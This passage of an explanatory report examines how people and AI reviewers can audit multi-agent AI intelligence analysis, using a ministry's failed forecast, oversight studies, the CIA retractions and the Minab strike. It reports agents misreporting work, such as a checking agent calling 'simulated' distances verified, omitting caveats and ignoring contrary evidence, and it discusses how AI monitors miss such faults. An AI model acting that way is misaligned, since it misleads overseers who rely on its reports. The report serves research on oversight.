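| 18 from the list, 6 at random from the rest | 92% | 14% |

The mixed sample works almost as well as checking only the listed steps when the list is good, and it offers some protection when the list is bad. Over many assessments, the random part also shows how often the unlisted steps go wrong, so the ministry can find out whether its list needs changing.

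### Whether people notice the errors

A reviewer can examine a faulty step and still miss the fault. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues asked 800 online workers to read one AI-written explanation each and say whether it contained an error. The explanations defended moral judgments about a picture and a short scenario, and the researchers had planted errors in most of them. Participants noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the explanations that had none.

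The ministry's most important known fault is an omission. If its reviewer noticed omissions at the same 39% rate, a random sample of 24 calls would expose at least one of five faults about 18% of the time, rather than 41%. The true figure could be higher, because a reviewer with the original article open can compare it with the extract, and because some of Park and colleagues' participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

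Participants also noticed errors less often when the explanation sounded confident. They noticed them in 40% of cases when it used words like "clearly" and "definitely", compared with 50% when it used words like "might" and "perhaps". The confident wording barely changed how much they said they trusted the system, so asking reviewers about their trust would not have revealed the problem.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether showing people a model's reasoning helps them judge its answers. They showed 125 high-school graduates eight science and maths problems each, with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, much as an analyst approving a report can't look up whether a ban is coming.

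| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument but give little support for it for the full reasoning. People who read the full reasoning accepted more than half the wrong answers, about the same as people who read no reasoning. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

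The ministry could try the two-sided version with almost no extra work, because it already has one agent arguing for a ban and one arguing against. The approving analyst now sees only the drafting agent's account of their arguments. Extra text alone probably won't help much, though. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI model to help predict incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Adding a written analysis from a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the AI's prediction.

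Improving how the log is displayed has also had disappointing results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface for reviewing an agent that looks things up on the web. It listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made, and linked each one to the relevant step. Twelve employees of a technology company used it and a standard display to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They were right in 37 of 48 cases with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the standard one. They worked a little faster with the new interface, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the standard one.

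The study was small, and participants could search the web themselves, which may have hidden a real benefit. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and they tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic. One said they could verify particular facts but not whether the search had been complete. The ministry's analyst has the same difficulty with the 46 uncited documents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that listing and summarising an agent's steps, as most current systems do, creates an "illusion of accountability".

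A record of the reviewer's activity can add to that illusion. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. If the ministry logged every document its analyst opened, the committee would learn that the analyst had been busy, but it would still have to ask whether any of those documents could have shown that the 70% was wrong.

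These experiments mostly tested students, online workers and technology staff on tasks with right answers. Intelligence analysts may be more sceptical readers, but deadlines may also limit how much they check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with seventeen software developers, which suggest that professionals spot-check agents' work and rely on rules of thumb instead of reviewing all of it.

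Some intelligence professionals fear that review comes too late in any case. They argue that generative AI shapes how an analyst frames a question before anyone weighs the evidence, and that the analyst is then left to judge options a machine has drawn up. Junior analysts might also lose the exchanges with mentors that teach them to judge such options. No measurements support this argument, but it fits the ministry's case. The planning agent had written "the growing risk of a ban" before any other agent started work, and the approving analyst saw the question only in that form.

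### AI reviewers and who checks them

An AI reviewer can at least read the whole log. Park and colleagues gave six models the same task as their human participants, and the models were also weak at catching omissions. They caught 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details, but only 30% to 68% of omissions. Repeating the check helped little, since only 42% of the omissions were caught at least once when the researchers ran it five times on each explanation.

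The instructions mattered more. The detection rate for omissions rose from 31% with a general question to 79% when the prompt described the types of error, with false alarms on 20% of sound explanations in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions caught 90% but raised false alarms to 50%. If the same rates applied to the ministry's 240 calls, with five faulty omissions among them, the reviewer would get these results on average:

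| Instruction to the AI reviewer | Faulty calls flagged, out of 5 | Sound calls flagged, out of 235 |
|---|---|---|
| General question | 1.6 | 47 |
| Description of error types | 4.0 | 47 |
| Search for omissions | 4.5 | 118 |

With the second instruction, a person would have to read about 51 flagged calls to find four faulty ones, whereas 51 calls chosen at random would include only one. The third instruction more than doubles the reading and finds, on average, only half a fault more. An AI reviewer is therefore useful for deciding what a person should read, but not reliable enough to declare a log clean.

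These rates come from short explanations with one planted error, and logs are harder to review. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) cites a study, REFLECT, in which AI judges often failed to identify exactly what had gone wrong in an agent's run.

Reviewers inside a pipeline have a poor record too. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that 68 of them, or 72%, contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In 19 more, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its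 next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

An AI model labelled the runs, and no person has checked a sample of its labels. Where its choice of faulty step could be compared with the human labellers' choice, the two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. All 95 runs had also failed, and successful runs may contain plenty of contrary evidence that agents rightly ignored, so the 72% doesn't show that unused evidence predicts failure. The study does suggest that a reviewer should look for evidence the agents ignored. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read it could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, though they did not rerun any to find out. In the ministry's pipeline, this would mean giving the reviewer the 46 uncited documents and asking which weakened the case for a ban.

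A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Let `q` be the share of faults that each reviewer misses and `ρ` the correlation between their misses:

`P(both miss) = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)`

If two reviewers each miss 21% of faults independently, both miss only 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.70, which Begin and colleagues found among agents built on one model, both miss 16%, so the second reviewer adds very little. With the 0.40 they found for different models, both miss 11%. Those correlations come from bets on factual questions and can't be assumed to hold for reviewing logs. But they are a good reason to choose a reviewer from a different supplier and to give it the original documents instead of the drafting agent's notes.

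At some point the ministry needs to test the AI reviewer on logs with known faults, because adding a third AI to check it only postpones the problem. The ministry could take copies of old logs, delete the attribution from 20 extracts and count how many deletions the reviewer finds. If it found 16, its detection rate for that kind of fault would be between about 58% and 92%. A person should also examine a random sample of the steps the reviewer passed, because real faults may be subtler than planted ones.

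The reviewer should also have to cite its evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI monitors can identify important choices that an agent never disclosed to its user and point to the supporting evidence in the record. If a finding cites call 112, a person can check it in a couple of minutes, whereas a verdict of "verified" alone gives them nothing to check. A log entry saying that an agent ran a check is not enough either. ToxicBench, another test that *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* describes, counts how often agents adopt a corrupted value even after checking it.

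### Rating the finished assessment

Reviewers can avoid relying on the system's account of itself by setting the log aside and judging the two pages. ODNI already reviews human analysis this way. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, two evaluators separately rate a product against the nine tradecraft standards, mostly on a scale from "poor" to "excellent". They then discuss their ratings, and a third evaluator checks the result. The method is worth little if evaluators reach different verdicts on the same product, and such verdicts can have consequences, as the CIA's retractions in 2026 showed.

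Marcoci and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiments on this, in which postgraduate students rated reports on invented intelligence puzzles. In the first experiment, 41 students read ODNI's rating scale and applied it to 27 reports without further training. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the students' scores correlated weakly, also at 0.29, with the opinions of more experienced evaluators. In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes rating a practice report in small groups. Agreement among three raters rose to 0.61, and so did the correlation with the experienced evaluators.

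The second experiment covered so few reports that the true agreement could have been anywhere from zero to 0.89. Even after training, the students disagreed substantially about the qualities the committee would care about most: how well a report described its sources, how accurate its judgments were and how logically it argued.

A larger experiment gave a clearer picture. van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, discusses it as work by his own research group. Fifteen trained raters each scored 64 reports, and agreement depended heavily on how many people's scores the researchers averaged:

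| Number of raters averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

A single reviewer's rating is therefore weak evidence, and the ministry had only one reviewer. Three would be a sensible minimum for an important assessment. The raters were again newcomers to intelligence work. ODNI's evaluators may well agree more often, because they have more training and discuss their differences, but they also rate real products, which are harder to judge than puzzles that contain all the information needed to solve them.

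Agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that their ratings are meaningful. Marcoci and colleagues note that the system assumes people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Their experiments give some support to the first two assumptions but don't test the third. Some raters in the larger experiment complained of box-ticking because a report could earn a good mark for having separate headings or for offering even very weak evidence.

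That complaint matters more when AI agents do the writing. A human analyst who includes a section on alternatives has usually spent at least an hour or two thinking about them. A language model can produce the section in seconds, with all the right headings, even if the alternatives never had any chance of changing the estimate. National Intelligence University (2024) reports that champions and many critics of the standards regard them as necessary but not sufficient for good analysis, raising "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". Fluent AI systems may meet that minimum almost every time, so a high rating would do less to distinguish good work from bad.

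The evidence on structured techniques is no more reassuring. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, developed by the former CIA officer Richards Heuer. The analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, marks which evidence is inconsistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) summarise an earlier trial in which 50 intelligence analysts, half of them trained in the technique, were given a problem with four hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others, and their probabilities may have been less coherent and further from the correct ones.

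The comparison was imperfect because 80% of the untrained analysts drew up a similar table without being told to, and most of the trained ones ignored the rule about counting only inconsistencies. Dhami and colleagues then tested the table itself on 161 university students and staff. The standard layout did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports a belief, but swapping the rows and columns did. In a separate study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts showed no such bias to begin with.

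*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies should stop assuming a structured technique is better than nothing and should test these methods in rigorous trials. Structured techniques used by AI agents need the same testing. If the ministry's pipeline filled in a table of competing hypotheses, the committee could use it to see which evidence the agents had considered, but the table's presence would not be a reason to give the 70% judgment more credit.

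### Scoring the forecast

A forecast can also face a test that nobody's opinion enters into, once the six months are up. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

`score = (p − o)²`

`p` is the forecast probability, and `o` is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

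The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a ban has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. A rule that counted only whether "likely" events happened would not penalize the exaggeration.

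The ministry's score of 0.49 is some evidence against it, but far too little to show that its analysis was poor. An analyst who had said 40% instead of the ministry's 70% would have scored 0.16. But the absence of a ban is only twice as likely if the true chance of a ban was 40% than if it was 70%. A committee that initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now put the odds at two to one in favour of the lower one.

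The ministry needs many resolved forecasts before the average means much. Suppose its pipeline gives correct probabilities of 70%, and it wants to show that this beats always saying 50%. The 70% forecast scores better by 0.16 when the event happens and worse by 0.24 when it doesn't. On average it gains 0.04 per forecast, but the gain varies from one forecast to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.18. For an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at the usual 95% standard, the number of forecasts needed is roughly:

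`(2.8 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 165`

The 2.8 combines the 1.96 standard errors for the 95% standard with another 0.84 for the 80% chance. Bolder forecasts settle the matter sooner, and closer rivals take much longer:

| Pipeline's forecast, if correct | Rival's forecast | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | About 20 |
| 70% | 50% | About 165 |
| 70% | 60% | About 660 |

At 100 assessments a year with one forecast each, the ministry would need about 20 months to make 165 forecasts, plus six months for the last ones to resolve. By then the supplier would probably have replaced the model, so the score would describe a pipeline the ministry no longer used. The calculation also assumes that the events are unrelated. Ten forecasts about export bans in the same region might all fail because of one trade agreement, and would then provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

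The ministry can build a record faster by asking for more forecasts. Forecasting tournaments do this by having participants repeatedly forecast many events over a fixed period, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy contributions of past performance and individual differences* explains. An assessment of the mineral could include the chance that the foreign government publishes a draft order within 60 days, or that export volumes fall by a tenth. These outcomes would be related, but some would resolve early enough for the ministry to correct its main forecast. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* recommends that analysts combine well-defined forecasting questions and numerical probabilities with their existing techniques.

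Scoring a judgment requires a numerical probability. If the ministry had recorded only "likely", its score could have been anything from 0.30, if the word meant 55%, to 0.64, if it meant 80%. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, faced this problem when they scored 41 US intelligence reports, and had to ask five readers what probability each report implied. They compared those estimates with prices in a market where intelligence staff traded on the same questions, and concluded that the market was significantly more accurate. However, the readers had stated their own forecasts first, which may have influenced how they read the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion.

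The ministry's log also has such numbers for individual agents. The agent arguing for a ban gave 80% and would score 0.64, while the one arguing against gave 45% and would score 0.20. Ranking the two by these scores would be a mistake, since each had instructions to argue one side. If the ministry wants to score its agents, it should ask each one separately for an honest estimate and record it before the agent sees anyone else's.

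### The proposal to make the log the product

In The Cipher Brief in 2026, practitioners proposed building the whole analytic process around this kind of scoring. The analyst would record each judgment as structured data when making it: how reliable a source is, how credible its information is, how much weight it deserves and how one event affects another. Nobody could revise an entry afterwards. Software would use the entries to calculate forecasts, update them as news arrives and score them when events resolve. Customers would question the record through a chat system instead of waiting for a report.

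The ministry's forecast shows how this could help. Suppose the record put the chance that the draft export order existed at 90%, the chance of a ban if it existed at 75%, and the chance of a ban if it didn't at 20%. The overall chance of a ban would then be 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 70%. If the committee later learned that there had never been an order, the first judgment would score 0.81, and the committee could start by re-examining the trade journal and its unnamed official. If the order was real and the government shelved it, the first judgment would score 0.01 and the second 0.56, so the sources would not be at fault. The overall forecast would score 0.49 in both cases, so the committee couldn't tell from that score alone which judgment was wrong.

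The calculation also avoids part of the problem with written reasoning. If software computes the 70% from recorded numbers, the result necessarily depends on those numbers, and anyone can change one and see what happens. This holds even if an AI agent supplied the numbers. But the committee would then want to know why the agent put the chance of a ban at 75% and not 50%, and the agent's written reasons might again omit what influenced it.

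The practitioners propose that people supply the judgments, because a model's account of its reasoning is unreliable. But a person can also settle on 70% first and then adjust the weights until the software produces that figure, and the record would look the same as if the weights had come first. The better argument for human judgment is that the committee can question the analyst about it, and that the analyst has a reputation to lose.

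Judgment also seems unlikely to stay entirely human. In the proposed design, the system does the high-volume sorting and flagging, and the analyst accepts or challenges the results. The practitioners themselves describe such sorting as analysis. An analyst who never sees the mining minister's speech because the system ranked it low can't give it any weight. The chat system has a similar weakness, since it would summarise the record for the minister and could drop a caveat, as the search agent did.

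Some of the proposal's claims are too strong. The practitioners write that accuracy would become measurable for the first time in history, but Stastny and Lehner scored intelligence reports, though imperfectly, in 2018. The practitioners also say that the structure lets an agency trace a wrong judgment to a particular weighting. An agency can do this when a component turns out to be false, like the export order, but not when every component was reasonable and the outcome with a 30% chance occurred. If the agency lowered a weight after each such miss, its later forecasts would get worse.

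The authors build systems of this kind, so they have an interest in the idea, but they acknowledge that it lacks a long track record. They also say that the design makes analysts' accuracy easier to measure but doesn't by itself improve it. A fair trial would give one group of analysts the structured log and another their usual tools, put the same few hundred questions to both and compare their Brier scores. The ministry could start sooner and more cheaply by recording a handful of component probabilities with each assessment. A reviewer can read five probabilities in less than a minute and may eventually be able to check each one against events.

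## Turning a record into accountability: who answers, to whom, with what consequence

The parliamentary committee could now know that the search agent left out the unnamed official, that the planning agent wrote of "the growing risk of a ban", and that a newspaper column the assessment never cited made the agents more likely to forecast a ban. The committee still has to decide which people should answer for these faults in the failed forecast.

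### From a failed forecast to a person

Under Bovens's definition, the committee has to identify the actor, hear an explanation, ask questions, reach a judgment and decide on any consequences, in that order.

The eight agents can't be the accountable actor, since a reprimand would mean nothing to them. The ministry can replace a model or rewrite its instructions, but that is maintenance rather than a penalty. If intelligence is a delegation, as Martin describes it, then the minister delegated the question to the analysis unit, which delegated most of the work to the agents. The unit still owes the minister an explanation, which must now include why it trusted the pipeline with this question.

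The committee would do better to demand a few pages from the ministry that justify the judgment, with a record number for each statement, than to accept the whole log as an explanation. With only the log, the committee would have to work out the ministry's defence for itself. Its staff could check the pages against the log and look for omissions. If the log names confidential sources, perhaps only a few cleared staff may read it. The committee's members would then depend on a summary, which adds another handoff where details can be lost.

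Questioning people can supply evidence that the log lacks. The log shows that the duty analyst approved the assessment in about five minutes, but not whether the analyst had followed the country for twenty years or had never worked on it. The committee can also ask whether anyone had mentioned, perhaps by phone, that the minister already wanted to buy a stockpile.

The committee then has to judge the work by what the ministry could have known at the time. It also has to ask whether the faults affected the minister's decision. Suppose the stockpile cost $40 million and would have prevented an $80 million loss if the ban had come. Buying it made sense if the expected loss was greater than the cost:

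`p × 80 > 40, so p > 0.5`

At 70%, the minister was right to buy. If a sound analysis would have given 40%, the faults led the ministry to spend up to $40 million that it should have kept. But if a ban would have caused a $200 million loss, the threshold would have been 20%, and the minister should have bought the stockpile at either estimate. In that case, the faults would not have changed the decision.

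The committee can't tell from the log whether the assessment led the minister to order the stockpile, because the log ends when the analyst releases the assessment. The minister may have read only the first line, or ordered the stockpile a week earlier. Even with a complete log of the analysis, the committee also needs a record of what the minister's office received, asked and decided.

The consequences should reach whoever could have prevented each fault:

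| Fault | Who could have prevented it | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The search agent dropped the unnamed official | The manager who put the pipeline into use without a check of extracts against articles | The manager must add the check before the next run |
| The planning agent wrote "the growing risk of a ban" | The same manager, by testing how the planning agent words its instructions | The ministry suspends the pipeline's use for forecasts |
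| The analyst approved the text in about five minutes | The analyst, or whoever set the deadline | A reprimand for the analyst if there was time to check, and for the manager if there wasn't |
| The minister ignored the 30% chance of no ban | The minister | Parliament questions the minister |

The second fault is the hardest to assign, no matter how good the log is. No person wrote "the growing risk of a ban" or chose to slant the work. The manager can answer for using an untested pipeline, but a disciplinary body may struggle to connect that general failing to this particular loss. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find one who is responsible for it.

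### The person who signs

Under ODNI's rule, personnel remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, so they can't blame the machine. The rule doesn't settle which personnel should answer for the analysis, and the easiest person to find is the one whose staff number is on the approval.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system, protecting the system and its makers even if the operator had little control over what happened.

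One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was shut, because the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts heavily blamed the operators. An analyst who relies on a log entry reading "sources checked" is in a similar position, because the entry shows that the reliability agent ran, but the sources may still be bad.

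The quality of the writing can further reduce an analyst's control. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. An analyst with the formal power to reject a draft may still have little chance of noticing that it should be rejected.

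Without a named signatory, the committee has nobody to summon, because everyone who worked on the pipeline can point to someone else. Signing a judgment also gives a person a reason to read it properly. Signatures can work if the right people sign. Since 2002, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, and to certify that they are responsible for the internal controls and have evaluated them. These executives can change the controls, and knowingly signing a false certificate can be a crime.

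Elish's argument therefore counts more against making the duty analyst the only signatory than against signatures in general. The committee could test how much control the analyst had by asking which records the analyst could open, how much time the analyst had, and what had happened when analysts refused to sign. If the unit had issued 100 assessments in a year and its analysts had rejected none, they may not have been able to refuse in practice.

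A two-hour check of each of those assessments would take 200 hours, or 25 working days. Only a manager can provide that time, so the ministry should require two signatures. The analyst would sign to confirm that they checked the key judgment against its main sources. The manager would sign to confirm that they had the pipeline tested on this kind of question and gave the analyst enough time and access. The analyst should answer for the missing official if they had two hours and never opened the trade-journal article, but the manager should answer for it if the analyst had only five minutes.

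### The CIA's 19 retracted products

The CIA's February 2026 retractions were a consequence of review, and the dispute was about who had the right to judge the work. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had faulted the 19 products for weak tradecraft and a lack of independence from politics, and an internal CIA review had agreed.

The CIA published redacted versions of three of the retracted reports. They covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (July 2020), and women's role in radicalising and recruiting white violent extremists (October 2021). Lyngaas (2026) pointed out in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that the three came from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations.

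That spread is weak evidence that the board had not singled out one party's years in office, because the CIA chose which three to publish and officials did not identify the rest. A critic quoted in IBTimes UK's *CIA Bias* (2026) instead read the 2020 report as a case of Trump's allies alleging political slant inside Trump's own government.

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised Ratcliffe for correcting the record and said that earlier administrations had mixed analysis and politics "far too often". Mark Warner, the committee's top Democrat, replied that the board was no substitute for the CIA's independent judgment. The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026) reports both statements. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* reports that several former intelligence officials read the three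 reports and questioned the CIA's reasons for retracting them. It argues that the retractions could teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable.

Warner said in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that he wanted intelligence professionals to make such judgments. But if only the profession may judge its own work, no outside forum remains. The board was at least outside the CIA, but the president had appointed its members, which was a weakness because one of the charges was political bias. The CIA even described the three published reports as deviating from "the President's expectations" of independence, which made a politician's expectations the standard for independence from politics.

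The year before, Ratcliffe had instead asked career professionals to examine how the agencies produced their assessment of the 2016 election. The CIA announced the review in July 2025 and published it the same day (CIA 2025). Career staff know the standards better than appointees do, but these reviewers still worked for the director who had ordered the review.

A blind test would have been more convincing than either. Someone could remove the dates and authors from the 19 products, mix them with 19 unflagged ones on similar subjects, and have several trained outsiders rate all 38 against the nine tradecraft standards. If the flagged products scored clearly worse, the critics would have a much weaker case. A process record would help evaluate the charge of bias, because it could show who requested each report and how the conclusions changed between drafts.

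Political pressure could work faster when agents write the analysis. Human analysts take time to learn which conclusions are welcome, and some will object, complain to an ombuds or resign. An official who wants different conclusions from a pipeline can change one line of the planning agent's instructions, and every later assessment will start from it. The log would contain the new line, but someone outside that official's chain of command would have to notice it. An independent reviewer should automatically receive every change to the instructions.

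### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform built on Palantir software.

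Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for a strike on a school in Iran. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the region, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the military base next to it.

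An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times, as retold in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Critical databases also carried warnings that target intelligence was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed those warnings, according to CNN's sources in a story carried by KEYT. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency".

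It is still unclear how much AI contributed. O'Connor cites reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and warnings that were ignored. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the people who compiled the target lists. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

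These accounts could all be partly true. People may have let the data go stale, and a fast system may then have shown it to officers who had little time to question it. If the military kept the database histories, they could show who saw the warnings and who dismissed them. Without the findings, outsiders can't test Palantir's denial or the claims against it.

On July 13, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had given the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said that the general had submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM had held it since. By November 26, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released the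 findings.

Appointing an outside investigator was sensible, but it achieves little if the command under investigation can withhold the report. Investigators may also worry about their jobs. According to Egypt Independent, the Defense Intelligence Agency reviewed earlier strikes on nuclear sites without a request from CENTCOM, and its analysis undermined Trump's account of their success. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his post.

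Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He also said militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir was emphasising civilian protection by mid-November. Political pressure may therefore have influenced Palantir before any official finding did.

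### When auditing becomes a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's controls instead of its work. For example, they confirm that a hospital has a quality procedure, and people are reassured even though nobody has checked the treatment. Power wrote that such audits can fail by becoming disconnected from the real work and changing nothing, or by changing the work so much that people do whatever the auditors measure.

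An auditor at the ministry could confirm that the hashes were valid, the 14 citations led to real documents and a named analyst had approved the text. The assessment would pass even though nobody had compared an extract with its article. And once analysts learned that a five-minute review looks bad, they could leave the document open for an hour while doing something else. Average review time would rise, but the analysts might catch no more errors.

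In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford describe ten limits of transparency as a way to govern algorithmic systems. For example, people who see a problem may have no power to act on it, an organisation can hide what matters by releasing far too much, and people can inspect the parts of a system without understanding how they work together. A parliamentary committee that received 1.2 million tokens and had no power to compel testimony would run into all three.

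Power's criticism is weaker if auditors have to find faults in the work itself. The ministry could plant faults in old logs for the auditor to find, as it would for an AI reviewer, or have the auditor rerun three assessments a year without their main sources. If the auditor kept missing the planted faults, the ministry would know the audit was a ritual.

One reply to Ananny and Crawford is that even a forum with power needs something to examine. METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI had kept transcripts. Ananny and Crawford want people to hold the whole arrangement of people and machines to account, and they don't argue for secrecy. Their warning applies best to an agency that offers its log in place of a hearing. A minister with a complete log and a clean annual audit might find it easier to refuse an inquiry, and the committee should not accept the log and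 audit as a substitute for one.

### What full logging costs

A store of complete logs would be valuable to a spy. In November 2026, the CIA and ODNI discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open-source intelligence. The New York Times broke the story, and Starks (2026) confirmed it in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*. A source told Starks that the exposure was limited and involved no classified information. Backus and Miller (2026) noted in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* that it was unclear at first what the hackers had obtained.

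By December 4, US officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China were responsible, according to the Times report retold in Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). According to IANS's summary of the same report, *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), the hackers most likely used an open-source AI tool in a series of breaches that also affected the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

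Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress explained to Starks why an unclassified system is worth attacking. The news stories and satellite images in it are not secret, but a spy who can see what analysts search for learns about their priorities and blind spots. An agent log would reveal far more. The ministry's log contains the agents' searches, rejected arguments, doubts about each source and unpublished estimates. If the mineral's sellers had read it in the first week, they could have raised their prices before the minister bought anything.

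The Cipher Brief's practitioners want the log of analysis to be searchable and indexed, which would help a thief as much as an auditor. A ministry that produced 100 assessments a year and kept its logs for five years would hold the logs of 500 assessments.

The ministry could reduce the damage from a theft by encrypting each log with its own key and dividing the key among the ministry, the committee's clerk and an inspector, so that any two of them could open the log. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In a simple version, the key is the number 42, and the software picks a random slope, here 5, to define a line:

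`y = 42 + 5x`

The ministry receives the value at x = 1, which is 47. The clerk receives 52, the value at x = 2, and the inspector 57, the value at x = 3. Any two of these points determine the line, which gives 42 at x = 0. A single point could lie on a line that starts from any number, so one share is useless alone. (Real systems use huge numbers and do the arithmetic with remainders.)

A thief who broke into the ministry's store would then get only encrypted logs and one share of each key. The ministry couldn't block an inquiry by withholding its share, as long as someone outside held a copy of the encrypted log. But the ministry's analysts would need a second key-holder's help to reread an old log, and the software has to destroy the whole key after dividing it.

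Encryption does less to protect privacy, because the people who can open the log may misuse it. The log may name officials who spoke in confidence, and it records how long each analyst spent on each document, which a manager could use to rank staff by speed. The ministry should forbid using logs to decide pay and promotion, and should record each time someone opens one.

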